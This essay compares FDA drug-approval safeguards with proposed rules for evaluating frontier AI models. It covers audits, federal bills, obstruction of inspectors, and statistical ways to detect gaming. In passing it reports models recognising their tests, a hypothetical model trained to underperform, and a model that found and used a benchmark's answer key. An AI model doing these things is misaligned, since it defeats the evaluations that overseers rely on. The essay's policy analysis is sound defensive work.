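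Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared what drug companies had told the FDA with what doctors could read in medical journals. Of 74 trials, the FDA considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them sound positive. A reader of the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. Turner and colleagues could make this comparison only because the companies had to give the FDA their failed trials too.

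Leaving out failures does a lot of damage to the statistics. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. By the usual threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, so it passes two out of two only once in 1,600 attempts. But if its maker could run ten trials and submit the best two, the chance of passing would be

1 − 0.975¹⁰ − 10 × 0.025 × 0.975⁹ ≈ 2.5%,

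or about one in 40. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that repeats a safety evaluation until it gets two good results.

Drug regulators have developed several safeguards against this, and most of them would work for AI.

The simplest option is to agree on the test in advance. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days. For a major trial, it can also ask the FDA to agree in writing that the design would support approval, and neither side can easily change the design after that. An agreed protocol for an AI evaluation could fix the questions, the pass mark, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts before anyone has seen a score. This would help with skimpy elicitation in particular, because the protocol would set how much effort is enough.

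The FDA also has rules about how to run a laboratory, which it issued in 1978 after inspectors found animal studies that were badly run and in some cases partly invented. Each study needs a written protocol, a named director and a quality assurance unit independent of the people doing the work, and the laboratory must keep the raw data. An AI company could similarly keep every transcript and a copy of the exact model it tested, and have someone outside the product team check the results.

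Drug companies also submit their results patient by patient, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. The equivalent for AI models is their full written reasoning, where Apollo found Muse Spark identifying its tests. Without that reasoning, an outside tester can't see why a model behaved well.

The last safeguard is to repeat the test independently. The FDA rarely does this for clinical trials, which can take years and cost tens of millions of dollars, although it does test samples from some batches of vaccine. An AI evaluation is usually much cheaper to repeat, and a tester with access to the model can often rerun it in days. AI regulators would therefore have less excuse than the FDA for relying on the maker's results. However, a model that detected the test the first time may well detect it again.

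### Proving that a danger is absent

Drug companies have an incentive to test properly that AI developers lack. A company that tests an effective drug carelessly, or on too few patients, will probably miss the benefit and fail to get approval. An AI developer passes a test of dangerous capabilities by finding nothing, so it has an incentive to test poorly. A law that demanded only "substantial evidence" from AI developers might therefore reward weak tests.

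The FDA faced a similar problem with side effects. In 2008, after reports that a diabetes drug might cause heart attacks, it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to estimate how much their products increased the risk of heart problems. Before approval, the top of the estimate's margin of error had to be below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. If it was 1.3 or higher, the company had to do more research after approval. A small trial gives a wide margin of error, so a company that tested too few patients would fail even if it had recorded no extra heart attacks.

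The same approach could work for AI. If a tester makes n independent attempts to get help with a weapon and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, the developer can claim only that fewer than 1% would succeed. To claim that fewer than one in 10,000 would succeed, it needs 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. A regulator that set the permitted rate would give developers a reason to test more.

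The formula assumes that the tester's attempts resemble those of real attackers. Thirty thousand weak attempts prove very little, so the regulator would also have to set a standard for the quality of the attempts and revise it as attackers improved. The old phrase "all methods reasonably applicable" would be a good starting point, because a developer that ignored a known elicitation method would fail for that reason alone.

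### An FDA for AI?

Andrew Tutt proposed a premarket regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) because he thought the harms of complex algorithms would be too hard to predict and trace for courts to deal with afterwards. The idea became popular in 2023, when Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create a licensing agency and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the FDA's. It quickly lost popularity, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how governments turned from licensing to requiring companies to write and publish their own safety frameworks.

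The main argument for requiring approval is that it produces evidence. Nobody would have run most of the trials that exposed useless drugs if the law had not required them. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends a series of approval gates at which AI developers would have to demonstrate safety.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a minimum amount of experiment. They list four respects in which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, is a poor fit for it:

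- It is hard to say what the product is.
- Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, or even what all of them are.
- The risks can spread beyond the people who use the product.
- Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and running one system.

Drug-style rules are harder to apply to AI models because a drug is a fixed substance for a stated use, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks and customers use it for many purposes. This difficulty is probably manageable. Drug makers also change how they make their drugs, and the FDA regulates those changes according to risk. Companies need approval before making major changes but can list minor ones in an annual report. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance.

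Shared work is also familiar. The guaranty system described earlier already divides responsibility between suppliers and dealers.

The other two objections are more serious. The FDA can estimate a drug's risks from a few thousand patients, but nobody can run a trial of the worst things an AI model might do. And a patient in a drug trial accepts a risk mainly to themselves, while a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a virus endangers people who never agreed to the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI risks arise during development, so approval just before sale could come too late. That is a reason to require approval earlier rather than to abandon it, and the FDA already reviews a drug before its first human trial as well as before its sale.

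Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they would like regulators to learn from lighter forms of regulation and better tests first. That is reasonable if there is time.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients lost more from going without new drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Others have disputed how much of the decline was due to the law, partly because the decline had begun earlier. Guha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that regulators may lack the technical means to license AI and that licences can favour large established companies.

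Volkswagen is the most troubling precedent for gaming. A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car in the United States, and Volkswagen had certificates for the diesels that cheated on emissions tests. Requiring approval makes a good test result much more valuable, and so more profitable to fake. A regulator that requires approval but leaves the maker in charge of the test, or uses a test the product can recognise, could make gaming worse.

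### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, and find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals assign testing and the release decision to different people.

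| Bill | Who does the outside testing | Who decides on release | Nearest rule for food or drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model | Ordinary food, with audits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, which must approve first | New drugs since 1962 |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | New drugs from 1938 to 1962 |

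The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The version they introduced in July 2026 required independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Its duties varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision added AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk. The bill still has no binding federal safety standards. If an auditor and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe enough, no federal standard would settle the matter, and the government would have to decide whether the case was bad enough to justify blocking the model.

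Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an FDA for AI because it would require developers to get approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Much would depend on the private organisations that did the tests. A regulator that received only their conclusions could miss unfavourable results, as did doctors who read about antidepressants in journals.

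The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Of the three designs, this is the best against gaming, because a developer could not choose its tester and the tester could see how the company trained the model. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Based on the description in Hashim and colleagues' comparison, though, officials would still have to step in to stop a model that met the standards but seemed unacceptably dangerous, as Kelsey had to with thalidomide.

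Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

Government testing needs staff, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, observes that a requirement to pass government review is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing. It adds that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. That seems right, since the government would have far fewer companies to deal with than the FDA, which has thousands.

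#### Who would pay?

Hashim and colleagues do not compare the bills' rules on payment, but how verifiers are paid matters a great deal for the two bills that rely on private ones. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to members of Congress, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

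This rule would stop a company from paying evaluators a bonus for a pass, but they would know that the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic's draft also leaves a heavy burden on the government, which could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

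Drug companies pay for their own reviews too. The fee for a typical new drug is more than $4 million, and such fees cover much of the FDA's review budget. But the FDA gets the fee whatever it decides, and a company cannot take its application to another agency instead. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could be funded in the same way.

Fees also create a problem, because the drug industry got review deadlines in return for paying them. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. AI companies are racing to release models, so the pressure for short deadlines would be intense.

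### Independent auditors

Independent auditing is a compromise between trusting the developer and having the government test everything. An auditor with access to confidential information checks the developer's claims and publishes a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

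They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them change. Expiry would cover a developer that passes an audit and then alters the model.

People who disagree on most other issues support auditing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in September that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, as quoted by Capitol Releases. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

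Competition among auditors helps only if they compete to be accurate, and auditors chosen by developers may compete to be lenient instead. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). About half of the plants were assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. Later they also earned more for being accurate. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited began to pollute less.

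The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. It also concerned smoke and waste water, which are much easier to measure than the honesty of a language model. Even so, it is a strong reason to prefer assigned auditors to the arrangement in Anthropic's draft. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar step, a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help to fund them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, make companies use standard contracts so that they cannot shop around, and impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

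Aviation is a popular model for this kind of system. Kierans and colleagues praise its documentation and outside validation of software, and argue that these have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an arrangement much like GRAS. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

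Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider neither the third nor the fourth feasible yet. Until the fourth level is feasible, even a careful and well-paid auditor has to take some of what the developer says on trust.

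## Obstructing inspectors and falsifying test records

Drug inspectors also have to rely largely on the company's own records, since they may spend only a few days in a factory. A company that expects a bad result can keep the inspectors out or falsify the records. Drug law penalises both, even if the drugs are fine.

### Adulterated without a defect

Section 374 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code allows FDA officials to enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. Section 331 prohibits a company from refusing them entry or withholding certain records. For a long time, this prohibition was a weak deterrent for companies with serious violations to hide, because refusing an inspection did not make their drugs illegal to sell. U.S. officials also could not force a foreign factory to let them in.

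In 2012 Congress added paragraph (j) to section 351. Under that paragraph, a drug is adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the factory "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The FDA does not have to test the drugs, and the rule applies even if they have no defects. Shipping adulterated drugs is illegal, and officials can seize them or stop them at the border, so a company that obstructs an inspection to protect its sales can lose those sales.

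The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) sets out what the agency regards as obstruction, though as guidance it does not bind the courts. A company delays an inspection if it leaves the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without documents or anyone to question. It denies one if it sends the staff home and tells the inspector that nothing is in production. The FDA also treats any statement meant to mislead the inspector as a denial, so on its reading a lie can make a drug legally adulterated, as other denials can.

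Under the guidance, a company limits an inspection if it stops production to prevent the inspector from watching, or refuses to give samples. It also limits an inspection if it blacks out information that the FDA is entitled to see, deletes columns from a spreadsheet, or locks the file so that inspectors cannot search or sort it. A company can also refuse an inspection passively, by not unlocking a door or by not answering the phone when staff are obviously at work.

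The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delaying an inspection or placing conditions on it. A company can require an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. It can take longer to produce records that are in another language, stored elsewhere or very numerous. A factory that makes a drug only once a month can ask for a different date so that the inspector can see production. Nearly all these explanations affect when or how the inspector sees something, but not what the inspector eventually sees. That would be a good test for explanations in AI evaluations too.

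### The generic drug scandal

The worst known case of companies faking drug samples involved generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name ones. The maker of a generic does not have to repeat the original clinical trials, but it must show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the active ingredient to about the same extent and at about the same speed. A company whose copy might fail can cheat by testing the brand-name drug against itself.

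Vitarine Pharmaceuticals of New Jersey sent the FDA test results for Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure drug, as if they were for its own drug. According to IRE, an association of investigative journalists that summarised the Wall Street Journal's 1989 account, a Vitarine employee opened another company's capsules and had the contents tested, and Vitarine made millions of dollars after the FDA approved its drug. Citeline's *PARs GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH* reported that the test drug was Dyazide inside Vitarine capsules. An AI developer that submits one model for evaluation and releases another does much the same thing. Meta did this when it entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, though unlike Vitarine, it partly disclosed the difference.

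Bolar Pharmaceutical of New York had also submitted Dyazide in place of its own copy. In June 1989, just before FDA investigators visited PharmaKinetics, the contract laboratory that had done the tests, two Bolar executives, including the company's president, Robert Shulman, went there and switched the samples. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet, in *BOLAR VITARINE AND EXECS RAISFELD AND JORDAN INDICTED*, reported that Shulman pleaded guilty to charges that included false statements to the FDA and obstruction. Mark Perkal, a PharmaKinetics executive, pleaded guilty to letting the Bolar executives switch the samples.

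PharmaKinetics had suspected Bolar of substitution years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* reports that the laboratory wrote to Bolar in 1982 questioning the identity of a product it was testing. Bolar then supplied tablets that appeared legitimate, the testing went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA found the letter only when it investigated the industry several years later. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for its business might also raise its suspicions only with the developer, so a statute should require it to tell the regulator.

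Other companies obstructed inspectors more directly. When an FDA investigator at Par Pharmaceutical asked to examine a sample from an earlier test, R. K. Patel substituted one from current production. Prosecutors charged Bolar's former research director, Gena Finelli, with telling her chemists to lie to inspectors about whether their laboratory notebooks existed. They alleged that a company officer had directed her to do it, according to Pink Sheet's *BOLAR's FORMER R&D DIRECTOR FINELLI CHARGED WITH OBSTRUCTING FDA INSPECTION*. Lachman Consultants (2014), a firm that advises drug companies, recalls that some factories had secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls.

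None of this proved that the generic drugs were bad. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that when the FDA asked Bolar to recall an antibiotic, its spokesman said the apparent substitution made it impossible to assure that the drug was equivalent to the brand-name one. This uncertainty is the best reason to punish fake tests without waiting for evidence of harm.

### How the FDA and Congress responded

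In 1991 the FDA adopted a policy on fraud and untrue statements, usually called the application integrity policy. If the FDA finds that a company has submitted false data in a way that casts doubt on its other data, it can stop reviewing the company's pending applications. Review resumes only after the company has identified the people responsible, had an outside consultant audit its data and corrected the problems. The company has to restore confidence in its applications even if the FDA has not proved that every one of them is false.

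FDA staff still need to check the audits. American Therapeutics, one of the first companies implicated in the scandal, temporarily shut down so that the agency could study its full-scale audit. Pink Sheet reported that an FDA official told Congress that spot checks of companies' audits had found some significant discrepancies the audits had missed.

A freeze would be a severe penalty for an AI developer, because a few months' delay can leave its best model behind its competitors'. But it only works where the developer needs approval, as it would under a law like the MONITOR Act, because otherwise there is no application to freeze.

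The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval under section 355 if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, even if the drug turns out to work. Pink Sheet reported that the agency began withdrawing approval of Bolar's versions of Dyazide and the antibiotic.

The FDA has not always been so strict. It concluded that work done between 2005 and 2009 at a Houston laboratory owned by Cetero, a contract research company, might be worthless. About 100 drugs, 81 of them generics, had won approval at least partly on the basis of the laboratory's tests. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* criticises the agency for leaving them on sale. The agency faced a dilemma, since removing 100 drugs at once could have hurt patients. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI model that hospitals and banks had come to depend on,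 and a developer might count on that.

Congress added debarment in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. A person convicted of a felony connected with the development or approval of a drug may never again work in any capacity for a company with a drug approved or under review. A company convicted of a felony over a generic drug application can lose the right to submit new ones for one to ten years. By April 2009 the FDA had debarred 73 people, 64 permanently. It first debarred a company in 2018.

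Debarment could work well in AI because few companies build the most advanced models, so a banned executive would have few places to go. But a lifetime ban from every job at those companies seems too harsh for a junior engineer who followed orders. Barring such engineers from evaluations and release decisions would probably be enough.

### Ranbaxy

The FDA used its integrity policy against Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest makers of generic drugs. In February 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from the company's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India. It said at the time that it had found no health risk in Ranbaxy's drugs already on sale.

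Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013 to seven felonies, three concerning adulterated drugs and four concerning false statements to the FDA. The company admitted giving false dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its strength and purity over time. Some tests that should have been months apart took place on the same day or within a few days of each other. Staff had also refrigerated samples for unknown periods before testing them, so the results gave little evidence of how the drugs would keep on a warm pharmacy shelf.

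Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, including $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee who had reported the fraud, received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement. Prosecutors charged no individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the three-month prison sentences each of the DeCosters received, since they had not lied to the FDA.

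The integrity policy applied to only one Ranbaxy factory, so in 2011 the FDA could still approve the company's generic version of Lipitor, a bestselling cholesterol drug, for manufacture in New Jersey. An AI developer usually has one evaluation team for all its models, so a similar exception would be harder to justify.

### Lying to the government

Two general federal crimes apply to AI companies as much as to drug companies. Under section 1001 of title 18, a person who knowingly and wilfully lies about a material fact in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The section also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device".

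Section 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly falsify, hide or destroy a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper handling of any other matter within an agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A manager who deletes test logs because an inquiry seems likely can be guilty even if no investigation has begun.

These crimes less clearly cover a test that the developer did not have to take. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has examined models under voluntary agreements. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had voluntarily told the FBI a false story about a kidnapping so that agents would look for his wife. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 covers every matter that an agency has authority to deal with. Testing AI models is part of CAISI's work, so a developer that falsely told CAISI "this is the model we will release"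 would probably commit a crime.

Silence is harder to prosecute. Suppose a developer trains its model to fail biology questions and hands it over without comment. The developer has told no lie, so prosecutors would have to argue that it hid a material fact, and courts have generally required a specific legal duty to disclose that fact. David Safavian, a federal official, left out facts when he asked government ethics advisers about a golf trip with a lobbyist. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that choosing to ask for advice did not give him a duty to volunteer those facts. A developer that chose to be tested could make a similar argument.

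The simplest remedy is to have developers sign a statement about the model they submit for testing. Arena already requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the released one. CAISI could ask for the same confirmation, along with a statement that nobody trained the model to underperform or to recognise the test. Lying in that document would clearly fall under section 1001.

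A developer that lies to a private evaluator may also commit a crime if it knows the evaluator will pass the lies on to a federal agency. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person, even an innocent one, to do the forbidden act. This would matter under the two bills that rely on private verification organisations. If the evaluator's report goes only to the developer and the public, prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as those on fraud.

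Neither section protects the UK's institute, because both concern matters within the jurisdiction of the US government. British prosecutors could consider the Fraud Act 2006, which covers dishonest false statements made to gain money or cause a loss. (The EU can fine developers that mislead its AI Office.)

None of these crimes requires a developer to take a voluntary test. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. In December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and was still testing the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*). A developer may have harmless reasons to decline, but if the law punishes lying in a test and allows developers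 to refuse the test, a dishonest developer can easily avoid liability by refusing. Section 351(j) removed that option for drugs.

### What would "limiting" an AI evaluation mean?

Most of the FDA's examples of limiting an inspection have fairly close equivalents in AI.

| FDA's example | AI equivalent | Explanation that might be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the inspector watch production for an unreasonably short time | Giving the tester three days with the model | The tester can run enough attempts in parallel |
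| Stopping production during the visit | Supplying a weaker version | The tester knows, and will test the final version before release |
| Deleting columns from a spreadsheet | Supplying the model's answers without its written reasoning | The tester can read the reasoning at the company's offices |
| Blacking out information the FDA may inspect | Blacking out the company's own earlier test results | The passage has nothing to do with the evaluation |

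Giving testers too little time can keep them from finding dangerous failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 5,000 attempts, and a tester can make 1,000 attempts a day. The tester has an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure in ten days, but only a 33% chance in two. The number of attempts matters more than the number of days, so a statute should set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum level for any usage limits.

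Supplying a weaker version of the model is the most serious of the four because the tester may never notice. A tester who gets too little time or no logs knows it and can say so in the report. To prevent substitution, a regulator could follow the FDA, which usually does not announce routine drug inspections. An AI evaluator could question the deployed model without warning through an ordinary customer account and compare its answers with those of the model supplied for testing.

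### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It can be hard to distinguish protecting secrets from limiting an evaluation, even when a developer is unusually open. From August to October 2026, staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

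Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason, quoted in the report, was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

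These redactions would not count as limiting an inspection under the FDA's standard, because the FDA objects when a company hides information from the inspector, and METR had seen the evidence. The FDA also keeps companies' trade secrets from the public, but its inspectors can recommend a seizure or prosecution based on secret evidence. METR can only publish, so restrictions on what it publishes weaken it much more than they would weaken the FDA.

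In a closer case, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had no legal right to those figures, but if an official inspector had such a right, withdrawing them might well count as limiting an inspection. Even the FDA's inspection powers do not extend to financial data, and a company's division of computing power resembles a budget. But it also bears on safety, so a legislature would have to decide which consideration matters more.

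Counting redactions is a poor way to judge a developer's openness. Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole review. But this was a lighter review, and the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to remove. A rule that treated every redaction as obstruction would encourage developers to show evaluators as little as possible.

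It is more useful to ask whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Sato, of METR, listed what was missing from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then commented on the redactions in the public version, so readers could at least learn what an outsider thought of them. The arrangement also left room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

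### Trade secrets and security as excuses

Drug law generally lets inspectors see trade secrets, and officials who reveal them can be prosecuted. Section 374 excludes particular kinds of records from inspection, such as pricing, most personnel files and some research data. The FDA generally considers it reasonable to black out such material, because its inspectors have no right to see it. An AI statute could likewise exclude salaries and customer contracts. It should not exclude training methods, since an evaluator may need them to find out whether the developer trained the model to recognise tests.

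Anthropic's redactions led to a dispute over this kind of confidential access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked the company for the full METR report in November 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on the company's behalf on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that secrecy from the public did not rule out confidential disclosure to his committee, and asked for the report by 11 December.

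Byrne is right about the principle, and the FDA has worked that way for decades. But such secrets are safer with an agency whose staff can go to prison for leaking them than with a committee of politicians. Anthropic's reason is also partly about safety, because information that speeds up every developer could make the competition between them more dangerous. The best recipient would probably be a government testing body with vetted staff, which could confirm whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

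Security is a stronger excuse than commercial secrecy. A stolen copy of a dangerous model could do great harm, and detailed results of a weapons test might help an attacker. The FDA's rule on protective clothing suggests that a developer could make evaluators work in a secure room, on the developer's computers, without taking any files away, but could not cite security to withhold the logs altogether.

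### How heavy should the penalty be?

If section 351(j) were copied word for word into AI law, it would be illegal to offer a model whose developer handed over some logs a week late without a good reason. That would be a drastic result for a safe model used by millions of people. In practice, the FDA tempers its rules. When it blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs over manufacturing problems in 2008, it exempted an antiviral drug because Ranbaxy was the only supplier to the United States.

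For minor obstruction, a regulator could extend the test by the number of days the developer wasted and delay the release accordingly. If logs were missing, it could assume that they were unfavourable. For example, a developer that withheld the model's reasoning could not claim that the model did not notice it was being tested. The full penalty, which treats the model as illegal regardless of its real behaviour, would then apply to developers that refused the test or secretly supplied a different model.

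## How gaming can be proved

A developer that secretly gives testers a different model is unlikely to admit it, so a regulator needs other evidence. It must show either that the tested and released models differ or that a single model behaves differently during testing, and that the difference is large enough to matter. For offences that depend on fault, it must also show that the developer caused the difference or knew about it.

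Outside tests can often show that the gap exists, but they seldom show who is to blame for it, because fraud, carelessness and bad luck can all produce the same scores. The no-fault misdemeanour described earlier is attractive in practice partly because it requires proof only of the gap.

### Checking that it is the same model

A tester who has the model's files can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the files changes. If the tested and released files have the same hash, they are identical. The comparison also has to cover the instructions, filters and settings the company adds when it runs the files, because these can change how the model behaves.

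When a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can compare only its answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) put 500 selected questions to each of 16 online services and compared the replies with answers they had collected earlier. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method works only if someone kept the original answers, and a match shows that the service still behaves like the tested model but not that it runs the same files.

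Honest companies also change settings without announcing it, which is the main innocent explanation for a mismatch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to allow for this when testing whether a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A change of settings tends to shift these scores together, so the auditor corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, the method detected a cheaper model handling 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-positive rate was no higher than 7% for any of 26 honest services. In one set-up, however, it never detected the 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

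The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so a regulator would have to require the developer to deposit one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists "benchmark evasion" among the tricks an auditor must plan for, so the auditor's questions should look like ordinary customers' requests.

### Published questions and new ones

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 90% on 500 published questions. A regulator writes 500 new questions of equal difficulty, and the model gets 78% of them right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck, is

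√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is therefore about 5.2 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a million attempts.

The gap also gives a rough estimate of the share of questions that leaked. If the model gets every memorised question right and 78% of the rest, the memorised share f satisfies 0.78 + 0.22f = 0.90, so f is about 55%.

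A gap between a model's scores on the test questions and on new ones doesn't show how the test questions got into the training data. Suppose a judge initially thinks accidental leakage is four times as likely as deliberate training on the test. Both would produce the same gap, so seeing it shouldn't change the judge's estimate. Testing the model on 5,000 new questions would make the judge more certain of the gap but wouldn't change those odds.

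Test questions leak into training data by accident often enough to take seriously, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language skills, keeps its questions private for this reason. Testers can also cause leaks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that researchers found ChatGPT's scores on some tests improved after other people had published papers evaluating it, which suggests that the testers' conversations had ended up in its training data. A model can also find the answers during a test, without having seen them in training. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark during a web-research test, found the answer key and used it.

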